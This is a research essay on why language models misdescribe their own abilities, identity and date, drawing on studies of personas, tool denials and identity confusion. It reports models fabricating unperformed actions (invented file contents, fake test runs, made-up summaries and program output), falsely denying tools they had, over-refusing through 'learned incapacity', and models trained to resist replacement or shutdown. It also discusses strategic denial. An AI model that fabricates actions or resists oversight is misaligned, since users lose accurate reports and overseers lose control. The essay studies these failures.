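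Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues (2021), in *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, studied 44 people with memory problems short of dementia and 29 healthy people, and concluded that unawareness of memory difficulties is characteristic of people already developing Alzheimer's disease. But *Awareness of episodic memory and meta-cognitive profiles* describes two patterns at a still earlier stage. Some people lack insight into their decline, while others are unusually aware of subtle changes and may see a doctor about them. The second group has evidently revised its self-model, perhaps before the change is obvious to anyone else. Researchers don't yet know whether the second group later loses that awareness or has a different form of the disease.

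## Where a language model's description of itself comes from

K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease, described her own former personality, but a language model that gets its abilities wrong may be describing a different system, because most of what it has learned about AI comes from text that people wrote before it existed.

According to Yazan's *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), assistants build answers about themselves from their training data, the norms they learned in post-training and the prompt. By the time a user asks, the training data may be years old and the post-training months old, while the prompt is new. These sources can conflict, and a wrong answer may come from any of them.

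### Characters learned from text

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue documents, many of which have people in them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. From stories, speeches and forum arguments, it learns to imitate a huge variety of characters, which Marks and colleagues call personas.

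Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that post-training picks out one persona, the Assistant, and refines it rather than creating a new character, and that users then talk mainly to the Assistant. The researchers credit others with the basic idea and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

Early in post-training, the model learns that the Assistant is an AI. If the persona view is right, it will fill in the character from its pretraining text about AIs, including fiction. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the opening of its private reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock goal of AIs in takeover stories. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training taught Claude this goal. But their opening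 phrase practically invited such a story, so the experiment is better evidence of where the model's self-descriptions come from than of what it would say unprompted.

Models' descriptions of themselves also draw on text about humans. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie.

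The text that matters most for outdated self-models is about earlier chatbots. Marks and colleagues think that such text already influences the personas of current assistants, and that each generation may add to the idea of an AI assistant that the next one builds on. A self-description taken from an earlier chatbot is outdated. The paperclip goal, by contrast, was never accurate for any system, and newer text would not necessarily remove it.

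A model can therefore give a fluent and consistent description of itself that contains no information about that particular model. This fits the finding in *Strangers to Themselves* that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. The errors should also reflect what chatbots were typically like when people wrote the text the model learned from. For example, a model that learned from accounts of chatbots without search should tend to say that it can't search, even if it can.

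Some of these errors have a simpler explanation. Developers write or select sample conversations for post-training, and a model may deny an ability because the assistant in those conversations denied it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare models before and after post-training.

There is good evidence, though, that descriptions of an assistant can by themselves affect how a model behaves. Berglund and colleagues, whose experiment Marks and colleagues cite, trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training had included no examples of this. A real product name might have the same effect. If a system prompt tells a new model that it is ChatGPT, the model could draw on several years of text about what ChatGPT can't do.

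### What post-training adds

Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) therefore regard the usual assistant as a blend of whatever suitable voices happened to be in the pretraining text, only weakly fixed by post-training. They experiment with writing the assistant's voice into the pretraining text. Yazan adds that the role of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant defines the assistant's purpose but not what it is.

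Yazan gave four models pairs of qualities and asked which one a future update to the model should improve. Honesty won 84% of its comparisons on average, and pride won fewer than 10%. The answers look a lot like a description of what an AI assistant is meant to be. But Yazan did not test models that had not been through post-training, so the study can't show that the preference for honesty came from post-training. For two of the four models, nearly half of the clear choices also flipped when the two options swapped places, so these answers evidently depended a good deal on the order of the options.

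Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, provide stronger evidence because they changed the training and compared the results. They took five models with publicly available weights and trained separate versions of each on 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. In one version, "I" referred to the model's weights. In others, it referred to the particular running process and its current conversation, or to the model's family, goal or preferences. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements.

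The training changed the models' choices as well as their answers. Versions that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a proposal to replace the weights and delete every copy. Versions that identified with the running process were 52 points more likely to reject terminating it. Before training, the models accepted an identical copy in another environment as themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. After training, the versions that identified with their weights did so in 70% of responses, and those that identified with the running process never did.

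These were choices in written scenarios, with no real deletion at stake. But the experiment shows that a modest amount of post-training can replace a model's self-description. If an outdated self-description survives in a finished product, one likely reason is that the developer did not train against it.

The experiment also shows that the sentence "I can't search the web" is ambiguous. It is true of every language model if "I" means the weights, which can't search anything on their own, but false if "I" means the system in the current session and the deployer has connected a search tool. Users nearly always want to know about the session, so an answer should be judged by the second reading.

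There is some evidence that models' sense of who they are centres on the Assistant. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Asvin G. had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of news articles in the voices of various characters, such as a librarian and a pirate, and then asked the ordinary Assistant whether it had written each one. The Assistant gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both.

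When G. put the question to the pirate and other distinctive characters, their answers depended on how predictable the text was for the character compared with the Assistant. He tried 22 other personas in the Assistant's place, and none worked as well. So this model's "self" seems to be a character rather than the machinery that produces it, as Marks and colleagues would expect. But the study covers only one model and concerns recognition of its own style, which may have little to do with knowing its own abilities.

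Post-training can also teach a self-description that was false from the start. For example, a developer that wants to keep the system prompt secret could train the model to say either that it doesn't know the prompt or that it can't disclose it. Marks and colleagues recommend the second answer, which is honest, because they think the first would teach the model to play a character who lies. Users may find it hard to tell a false self-description of this kind from one that used to be true.

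### The prompt and the tool list

The system prompt and tool list are the only sources that a deployer can tailor to the current session. They can change a self-description drastically. G. turned the Assistant into a pirate with the instruction "You are" followed by the character's name, and the pirate then judged for itself which texts it had written.

But a prompt covers only what the deployer puts in it. If it omits the date or the model's name, the model has to answer questions about them from its weights. A deployer may also forget to revise the prompt after adding a tool or switching to a newer model, which leaves the prompt itself out of date.

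When the prompt and the weights conflict, the model doesn't always follow the prompt. It produces each word from both together, and no separate step checks the answer against the tool list. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, began its answer with "No", then apologised and said the equation was true. They compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. They guess that it was combining two ideas of the Assistant, one who knows arithmetic and one who says no to simple yes-or-no questions because they tend to be tricks.

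The Google model that searched for the weather while denying that it had internet access may have been in a similar position. Its tool list made a search likely, but its training may have taught it to play a character who can't search. This is also a guess, since nobody has examined what happened inside that model.

### Three ways to fall behind

A model's description of itself can be out of date because the training text is old, because the deployer has changed the tools since training, or because something has changed during the session.

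To see how much the age of the text could matter, consider a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each of a set of tasks takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself usually works several times faster than the expert. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months. Text that is *t* months old therefore describes systems whose horizon was shorter by a factor of

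2^(*t* / 3.6)

For text nine months old, this is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. If the best current models could do tasks that take an expert ten hours, a forum post from nine months earlier would be about models that could do tasks that take an expert a little under two hours.

The gap can be longer than nine months. When Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture of Maduro, the version it used had a training cutoff 16 months earlier. The cutoff is the date of the newest text, and most of the pretraining text is older.

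The calculation illustrates how much the systems have changed, but it doesn't measure self-knowledge. A model's self-description might lag by more or less than that, or not at all. METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they don't test whether a model is right about having a search tool, which it either has or lacks.

The factor of 5.7 should also be read with care as a measure of ability, because equal factors do not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

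The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change would put the growth factor over nine months between about 4.8 and 6.9. The horizons of individual models were much less certain. An error affecting all the human times could change these horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift old and new models together and leave the ratio between them roughly the same.

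Because AI systems have gained abilities, older text about them should generally lead models to understate their own abilities. This would not always happen, since some advertisements, forecasts and science fiction credited AI with more than it could do.

If a developer adds or removes a tool after training, a model's self-description can be wrong even when its training text is recent. An accurate tool list would contain the correct information, although some models deny having the tool anyway. The size of this lag doesn't depend on the pace of AI progress, because a description can become outdated as soon as a deployer adds a tool.

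The prompt can also become outdated within a session. If a user of le Chat switches web search off halfway through a conversation, the earlier messages still contain successful searches, so the model has to give more weight to the latest information. The earlier messages also include the model's own statements. If it has said once that it can't open files, it may keep saying so, according to the persona view, because a consistent character would.

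### Models that name the wrong maker

A model can be wrong about basic facts about itself, such as who made it. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked 27 models questions such as "Who are you?" and found what they call identity confusion in seven of them (25.93%). They also collected earlier reports that Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, had claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 had identified itself as GPT-3 to people who used it through the programming interface.

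The GPT-4 case is the clearest example of an outdated self-description. Text from before GPT-4's release could contain little about GPT-4 but contained a great deal about GPT-3. Gemini-Pro's error looks more like a description of another company's product. The error occurred in Chinese, which also fits the persona view, since Chinese text about chatbots presumably mentions Wenxin far more often than Gemini.

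Google's earlier chatbot Bard made the same mistake. When a user asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes and denied that Google had. When the user repeated the question in English, Bard still named Baidu. The earlier answers in the conversation may have outweighed whatever Bard had learned from English text.

When language models misidentified themselves, people suspected plagiarism. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had given responses that seemed to confirm that OpenAI developed it, and critics wondered whether it was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and blamed widely used training data. Li and colleagues compared the outputs of these models with those of other models and found them clearly different. They conclude that the false claims were hallucinations (fluent but false statements) and did not come from copying.

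This is good evidence against a simple relabelled copy, but weaker evidence about the source of the error. A company could have trained its model partly on conversations with ChatGPT, and the model could have learned the name without its other text resembling ChatGPT's. Calling the error a hallucination also doesn't explain why the model gave that particular name. Li and colleagues come closer by arguing that a model has no knowledge of what it is unless developers provide it in post-training, and otherwise falls back on patterns from pretraining.

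Newer models still have this problem. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer. The share is almost the same as in 2024, but the two studies covered different sets of models, so we can't conclude that nothing has improved.

### Models that assume it is still last year

Models can also be wrong about the date. A user started a thread on Google's developer forum called *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (April 2025). The user reported that, in its reasoning, the model described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to the clock on the user's computer.

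The user told the model that it was 3 April 2025. The model reasoned that the user had probably made a typing error, but might also sincerely believe that it was 2025, be testing the model, or have a computer with the wrong date. It did not list the possibility that it was 2025. The model replied that, according to its "internal system clock", it was 3 April 2024. It kept the user's day and month and changed only the year.

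Another participant pointed out that a language model has no system clock. The model had apparently produced a year from its training data and then cited a system clock to support it, perhaps because text about computers so often mentions one.

Such errors can waste people's time. One participant was troubleshooting a computer network while the model repeatedly attributed the problem to a wrong date. Another reported that the Gemini website showed the correct date while the same model in Google's AI Studio, a site for developers, gave the year as 2024. The most plausible explanation in the thread is that the model had tools on the website that could supply the date, but had none by default in AI Studio. However, one user insisted that the AI Studio version had given the correct date a few days earlier. These anecdotes concern one company's models in 2025 and can't show how common the error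 is.

Even a model with no access to a calendar shouldn't assume that the current date is its training cutoff. Nobody can use a model before its training ends, so the cutoff is the earliest possible date for a conversation and one of the least likely. A sensible guess would add the months developers need to finish and release a model, plus part of the period when people use it. A model may also place its cutoff too early. People keep writing about any given month for years, so a model will have seen relatively little text about the months just before its cutoff.

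The persona view suggests why a model might not reason this way. If it is predicting what a character would say, the date is part of the character's setting. Marks and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then also gave the number of US states as 38. They suggest that the training had made a nineteenth-century Assistant seem more likely. Similarly, a model whose training text about assistants all dates from 2024 or earlier might present an Assistant who lives in 2024, unless the prompt indicates otherwise.

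### Patient and model, part by part

The error in the Gemini thread resembles one that stroke patients made in the London experiment. They noticed that they could not put on gloves, then predicted a moment later that they could. The comparison is easier to judge one part of the self-model at a time.

| Part | Patient | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What is stored | A representation of the body, from a lifetime of using it | A description in the weights, from text about AI systems and from post-training |
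| Evidence about the present | Sensation, sight and failed attempts | System prompt, tool list and conversation |
| What limits revision | Brain damage that discounts or loses the evidence | Weights that stay fixed between training runs |

A patient's stored body representation comes from his own body and was accurate until the stroke. A model has no such earlier period, and most of its stored description of itself comes from people's accounts of other systems. This makes it more like a patient who says he can move his arm because he knows that arms generally move. The closest match to the stroke patient is probably a model that succeeds an earlier version of the same product and repeats what people wrote about that version, but even that model never had the abilities it describes. The training process also makes these descriptions outdated, because when developers train a new version, much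 of the newest text about AI is about the previous one.

Lost sensation and neglect often cut patients off from evidence about the arm, whereas a model receives the full text of its prompt. If the deployer leaves out the date, though, the model has no evidence of it, a little like a patient who can't feel the arm. Once the user supplied the year, Gemini had that evidence but gave it almost no weight.

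In terms of the belief-updating formula, Gemini combined a very confident prior with evidence that it treated as unreliable. That is less unreasonable for a model than for a patient, whose evidence that an arm didn't move doesn't come from someone who might be lying. Users make typing errors, and some try to fool chatbots. In the same thread, a user who had sent a picture from a security camera persuaded Gemini that he was sending it from the future. A model that believed everything its users typed would be easy to mislead, so models need a way to distinguish users' claims from information supplied by the deployer.

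People with memory loss are a better comparison than stroke patients for a language model's failure to update its description of itself. Alzheimer's patients tested by Stewart and colleagues came to a more accurate view of their own memory but lost that view within an hour. Similarly, if a user convinces a model that the year is 2025, the correction lasts only until the conversation ends.

The mechanism is quite different, though. Brain damage in Alzheimer's disease prevents people from storing new information, whereas a model with fixed weights is working as its developers intended. Most stroke patients come to acknowledge their paralysis, and even K.C., the amnesic motorcyclist, apparently learned what his personality had become, but no number of conversations would do the same for a model whose weights don't change. Its developer, unlike a patient's doctor, can write a new self-description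 directly into the system, as Hao and Ho did with 1,200 short dialogues.

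## When models deny tools, browsing or memory they have

When ChatGPT wrote "I cannot access the internet" in early 2023, the statement was true. That March, the software developer Simon Willison pasted in a link to a Google document, and ChatGPT correctly replied that it could not open it. (On other occasions it claimed to have read web pages it could not access.) The statement became false once OpenAI gave paying customers a version that could browse.

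Digital Trends reported that OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing on 3 July 2023 because of a problem with paywalls, and the feature stayed off for a few months. Fortune remarked that its return in the autumn was announced only in notices on LinkedIn and X, without a blog post. By then ChatGPT had been telling people for most of a year that it couldn't browse, and many of those conversations were online, where later models could learn to repeat the denial.

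A participant in an OpenAI forum thread, *ChatGPT Plus not accessing the internet*, gave roughly this explanation. The model had a training cutoff of April 2023, which the participant said was before ChatGPT could browse at all. The participant also blamed the model's poor judgement about when to use its tools, which is a different fault because a model could describe its search tool correctly and still fail to call it.

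Denials of memory have a similar history. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past chats (Willison, 2025, *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*). Anthropic wrote in Claude's system prompt of 5 August 2025 that Claude "does not retain information across chats" (Anthropic, *System Prompts*). Six days later, according to its release notes, Anthropic let some paying customers ask Claude to search their past chats. The line was arguably still accurate, since Claude looked up old chats with a tool and carried nothing over by itself. But a customer who asked whether Claude could recall last week's conversation might have got a misleading "no".

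Mintlify hosts an unofficial copy of a later Claude prompt that tells the model to ignore earlier instructions denying access to previous conversations. If the copy is genuine, Anthropic had to override its own instructions.

### What users have reported

Most evidence of false denials comes from complaints. In *Issues with ChatGPT Search Functionality*, a ChatGPT subscriber, Banks, said that ChatGPT denied having internet access when asked for a web search, although search was available in that session. ChatGPT searched after several more requests. Another complaint in the same thread describes ChatGPT recommending government websites instead of searching. The user uploaded a screenshot to show that search was switched on and ordered ChatGPT to "do it now". ChatGPT asked for clarification before running the search.

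A customer of the search company Kagi complained that its assistant used to search the web on request but had recently begun to claim it couldn't, whether the customer chose Claude, Kimi or any other model. Models from several developers had started making the same denial in the same product, so their weights were an unlikely cause. Kagi had more likely changed a prompt or removed a tool, and if it had removed the search tool, the denials were true.

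These are anecdotes from annoyed people who could not see what the model had received, so they should be read with caution. CJR also reports that chatbot companies use automated routing systems to decide which questions need a web search, and that they don't disclose how the routing works. If a router withheld the search tool from one message, a model that denied having it would be right about that message, even though the product does offer search. Repeating the request might then work because the router made a different decision the second time.

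*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured false denials under controlled conditions. The researchers gave four small open-weight models a scheduler and a reminder tool, then sent requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." The models declined about 53 of the 772 requests that these tools could serve (6.9%). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, declined none.

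Of the four small models, Qwen3.5 9B declined 15% of the requests, Gemma 4 12B 9.3%, Ministral 3 14B 2.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 0.5%. This pattern looks more like general caution than an outdated self-description. Tang and colleagues observe that Gemma and Qwen, which declined most carefully when they had no tools, kept declining when they had them. Llama is the oldest of the four, so its training text should contain the least about assistants that can set reminders, and it should have refused most often if outdated text were the main cause. But comparing four models that differ in many ways isn't enough to be sure.

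Accurate information about limits can also make things worse. Tang and colleagues tried a "capability card", instructions that named the scheduling tools and told the model never to promise a later action without calling one. The card raised the rate of false refusals by 8.8 percentage points. However, when given a memory tool and a plain assistant prompt, none of the four models refused to remember something for next time. This is some evidence against a fixed habit of denying memory, but these requests don't test what a model says about the past.

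### One denial in 88 calls

In August 2026 a researcher found a case of a language model falsely denying that it had memory, and she had the complete record of it. She runs an assistant built around a commercial language model. Before each call, her software retrieves relevant notes from a database and inserts them into the prompt.

On 22 August she reminded the assistant that she had completed a course in AI safety, and added that she didn't know whether it knew. It replied that it had not known, that it had no memory of conversations before the current session, and that it was learning everything she told it for the first time. But the prompt included her message about the course from six days earlier, which her software had labelled as part of a previous conversation. The same message had been in the prompts of two other calls in the previous 15 minutes.

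About twenty hours later, in a scheduled run with no user present, the assistant mentioned its retrieved memories unprompted and noted that it and the user had discussed something in them before. So it could treat the inserted notes as memories.

She then searched 88 logged calls with memories in the prompt for similar denials. The search produced two matches, one of them a false alarm, which leaves one denial in 88, or 1.1%. She rightly regards it as an anecdote, because a single event in 88 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 6%. The search may also have missed denials that were worded differently, and memory probably never came up in many of the 88 calls.

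She found one published figure to compare it with. Yuan, Su and Yao reported in 2026 that between 0.4% and 1.4% of answers contradicted the memories that a system had retrieved. But they counted only wrong facts, such as giving April when the date in memory was March, and not cases in which a system denied having memories at all.

She considers four explanations and can't choose between them. One is that the model failed to attend to the notes, which came at the end of a long prompt. The error would then be missed context rather than an outdated self-description. But this doesn't explain where the denial came from, and the model may have been repeating a statement it learned in training that used to be true.

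Another possibility is that the model did not count the inserted notes as its own memory. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes between information in the weights, the contents of the current prompt, and records that a product stores outside the model and inserts when needed. If "memory" means the weights, the model was right that it had no memory of the earlier conversation. This isn't staleness either, because the problem is an unhelpful meaning of the word, not a past state of the system. This explanation also doesn't justify the model's claim that it was learning about the course for the first time.

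The third explanation is that the denial was a habitual phrase. Models often produce "I have no memory of previous conversations" by default, and the researcher's closing remark practically invited it. This is the only one of the four explanations that could count as a stale self-description, because the phrase was true of chatbots for years and the model would have kept it after somebody connected a memory. But it might also have been a polite formula with no self-model behind it.

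Strategic denial, in which the system knew about the record and had a reason to hide it, would require an accurate self-model, not an outdated one. The researcher mentions two events that might have given the assistant a motive. Earlier that day a logging program had stored a false record about it, and that evening she had accidentally sent it three messages announcing that she would suspend its right to opt out. She acknowledges that these events make the story easier to tell but add no evidence for it. The assistant also mentioned its memories unprompted the next day, which counts against strategic denial because a system that wanted to hide them would be unlikely to bring them up.

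She suggests renaming the memory block, which should change the answer if classification is the cause, and moving it, which should change the answer if attention is. Deleting her closing remark would test the habitual-phrase explanation. She stored the whole prompt, so she could rerun it as often as she liked. If it produces a denial half the time, about a hundred runs of each version would be plenty. If the rate is about 1%, reliably detecting a change that halved it would take more than 4,000 runs of each version.

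### Models that take a tool for a limit

A model can also underclaim because of information that is up to date. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has a tool it doesn't need. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects and gave each subject one tool. In each pair, one question needed the tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?") and the other needed only general knowledge ("Which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather?").

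The researchers asked six models the general-knowledge questions, first without the tool and then with it, and did not tell them whether to use it. Without the tool, the models answered 98.2% correctly, so they had the knowledge. With the tool available, they answered 63.5% correctly.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool | Called the tool | Correct, unneeded tool and added instruction |
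|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Flash-Lite's errors are the clearest cases of underclaiming. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. Given a tool for looking up the current weather, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It called the tool in 7.8% of trials, so unnecessary tool calls don't explain most of its failures.

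Llama, by contrast, called the tool in 76% of trials, and many of its wrong answers probably came from using the tool on questions it couldn't answer. Paturi and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers included a false statement about the model's abilities, so the drop of nearly 35 points measures all lost answers, and false denials account for only part of it.

They also tested whether it helps if the model has just used the tool successfully. Models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but lost 232 others that they had kept until then.

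Paturi and colleagues think the effect is strongest where the tool's function is closest to the question. The median score was only 37% for indefinite integrals, where the tool calculated definite ones. But it was highest, at 91%, for questions about units of measurement, where the tool converted units. One of those questions, how many metres there are in a kilometre, matched the tool's function very closely. Perhaps models did well there because calling the tool also produced the right answer.

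The researchers then added four sentences to the system prompt, explaining that tools are optional and that having them "does not limit your general knowledge". The average across the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0%. Llama gained 45.6 points, Flash-Lite 41.0, Flash 34.4 and Pro 27.8, while Grok, which had no room to improve, lost 2.4.

Paturi and colleagues warn that the instruction can discourage models from using a tool when they need it. On questions that needed the tool, GPT-OSS went from calling it 94.4% of the time to 72.4%, and its correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Pro also did worse on these questions. But Llama rose from 35.0% to 87.2% and Flash-Lite from 78.8% to 95.8%, so the average across models went up by about eight points. The instruction was worthwhile overall, though it made some models worse.

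Each model had only one tool and was asked each question only once per condition. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was from the same family as three of the models it judged, though favouritism is unlikely to explain a gap of this size because the judge had to check short factual answers.

Flash-Lite's claim that it could only provide weather information isn't outdated, because it was never true. The claim appeared when the tool was added, and the model's tool list was accurate. The model treated a list of extra abilities as a list of all its abilities. This is almost the reverse of AHP, where old knowledge outweighs good current evidence, because here current evidence outweighed old knowledge that was still correct.

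The mistake is also understandable. An assistant whose only tool is a weather service resembles a weather company's chatbot, and the company might want it to stick to the weather. A model that had learned to expect this could reasonably decline other questions, but it would be wrong to say it can't answer them. The instruction's success fits this explanation, because the instruction removed the reason to think the deployer wanted a narrow assistant.

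### How to find the cause of a denial

A false denial looks much the same whatever caused it, so an investigator needs the complete input and output of the call. The investigator should first check whether the denial was false, because the tool may not have been in that session, as perhaps happened at Kagi. Willison (2025) explains in *Claude Memory* that OpenAI automatically put details of past conversations into ChatGPT's prompt, whereas Claude at that time had to call a tool to search them. Claude could therefore have had access to memories even when its prompt contained none. Some tools may also be missing from the initial list. Anthropic's prompt of April 2026 tells Claude to search for further tools before concluding that it lacks an ability.

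If the model had the tool, the record shows whether the model called it and what the tool returned. A timeout or an error message means the tool failed. In that case, the model's "I can't access that" may be a poorly worded report of a real failure, as it perhaps was when Groq's system could not open a site.

The investigator should then check the prompt for an instruction to deny the ability. In March 2024 Anthropic added a line telling Claude that it could not open web addresses. Alex Albert of Anthropic explained that the line was there to stop Claude from thinking it could (quoted in Willison, 2024). If a deployer later connects a browser but leaves such a line in the prompt, the model is following its instructions when it denies the ability. The outdated self-description is then in the prompt, and deleting the line should stop the denials.

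If these checks show that the tool works and that there was no such instruction, the investigator has to experiment by running the same request many times, with and without one change, and comparing how often the model denies the ability.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed context | Move the tool description or memory next to the user's question | Denials become rarer |
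| Trained refusal | Ask for the same action on a harmless topic | The model does it, but still denies the ability on the original topic |
| Tool list read as a limit | Remove unrelated tools, or state that they don't limit the model | Denials become rarer |
| Stale self-description | Replace the tool with an equally simple one that nobody has written about | The model denies the familiar tool much more often than the new one |

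Trained refusals are hard to recognise because a model may describe a rule as an inability, which *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) calls "learned incapacity". In one example, a user complained that a model kept recommending its maker's more expensive service. The model agreed that the suspicion was natural but would not assess whether its own behaviour served the company's commercial interests, saying it lacked the information. The user suspected a rule against criticising the company. That may be right, but the example is weak evidence of one, because a model does have little information about why its maker trained it as it did. It would be more informative to ask the model whether another company's chatbot served that company's interests. If it readily made that assessment on equally little information, a rule would be the better explanation.

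The test for staleness compares how often a model denies having search or memory with how often it denies having a newly invented tool. Years of text describe chatbots that can't search the web or remember a conversation, but no text describes a chatbot that lacks the new tool. A model that denies all of these equally often is probably just cautious. One that uses the new tool but denies having search is likely to be repeating what was true of its predecessors. However, developers train models specifically to use search, which should make denials of search rarer and could hide some staleness. The test also doesn't show whether the old description came from pretraining or from the sample conversations used in post-training.

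Ruling out every other known explanation for a denial doesn't show that it is stale, because the cause could be one nobody has thought of. Causes can also combine. On 22 August, the model may have overlooked the notes and then fallen back on an old phrase. If so, moving the notes and removing the researcher's closing remark would each make denials rarer.

Ordinary users can't do most of this because they rarely see the prompt or the tool list. Willison (2026) points out in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that even Anthropic, which publishes its system prompts, leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. He got them by asking Claude to list every tool with an exact copy of its description. This relies on the model's account of itself, which is what's in doubt, but a report that a tool exists is more reliable than a denial. If Claude gives the same detailed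 description of a search tool in two separate chats, the tool almost certainly exists. If it lists no search tool, the user has learned little more than from the original denial.

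## When models claim tools, browsing or success they do not have

In March 2023 ChatGPT could not open web pages, but it often gave a summary when users pasted in an address and asked for one. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, showed that these summaries could be entirely made up. He invented four addresses on the technology news site Ars Technica, none of which led to a page, and asked ChatGPT to summarise each article.

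One of the addresses suggested that Taylor Swift was secretly a panda, and another that she had discovered a new breed of panda. ChatGPT declined to summarise these because they were fictional. The third address, dated March 2023, was about Swift arguing for science education. ChatGPT declined again because it took that month to be in the future. When Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT described a tweet that Swift had supposedly sent to mark a conference of science teachers.

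ChatGPT refused three of the four requests but never gave the real reason, that it could not open the pages. The refusals strengthened the illusion that it could. Willison, who had used ChatGPT since its launch, briefly wondered whether it had gained the ability, because it seemed to know that the panda articles did not exist. It had probably guessed this from the words in the addresses.

GPT-4, which came out shortly afterwards, sometimes replied that it could not access live websites and at other times invented an opinion piece by Swift. Willison could find no pattern. GPT-4 could evidently state its limits correctly, but it did not always do so when it mattered.

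Treating March 2023 as the future looks like an outdated assumption, but the claim to have read an article does not, because ChatGPT had never been able to browse. The simplest explanation for the claim is that, in text written by people, a request to summarise an article is usually followed by a summary.

### How often the early models admitted a limit

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied what happens when users ask a chatbot for something it cannot do. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so the results describe models that are now several generations old.

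The chatbot's public source code shows that it could not search the web, run code, receive files or remember earlier sessions, so any claim that it had done one of these things was false. Complaints on forums are harder to verify because users rarely say what the model had access to.

The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, and then read the 754 that remained after they had removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages. In 450 of these, the user had asked for something that required a missing ability. The chatbot explicitly said that it could not do something in 138 of the 450 (30.7%). The rate varied with the ability, as the four most common kinds of request show:

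| What the user assumed the chatbot could do | Conversations | With an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | 221 | 25.3% |
| Calculate like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% |
| Produce images, sound or other files | 62 | 62.9% |

The other 69% includes conversations in which the chatbot did not pretend. O'Brien and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses softer admissions. In some conversations the chatbot wrote a program for the user to run, or warned that its code might not match the real web page. In others it answered a sum without saying how it got the result, which is not a false claim. The researchers give examples of invented actions but did not count them.

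The chatbot may also be dishonest elsewhere in a conversation that contains a counted refusal. One user repeatedly asked the chatbot to show the contents of a log file. The file's location was only a placeholder from the chatbot's own sample code, and the chatbot said so at first. After several more requests, it made up the file's contents, a script to read the file, and the script's output.

Many of the other inventions were just as detailed. When a user asked the chatbot to test some code before submitting it, it replied that it had tested the code on another website. In response to a request to "remind me to call" someone in two days, it confirmed a reminder for 2pm, a time the user had not mentioned. Another user gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program and then displayed an "Output" with two combinations. Both added up to 389, but one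 included a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list.

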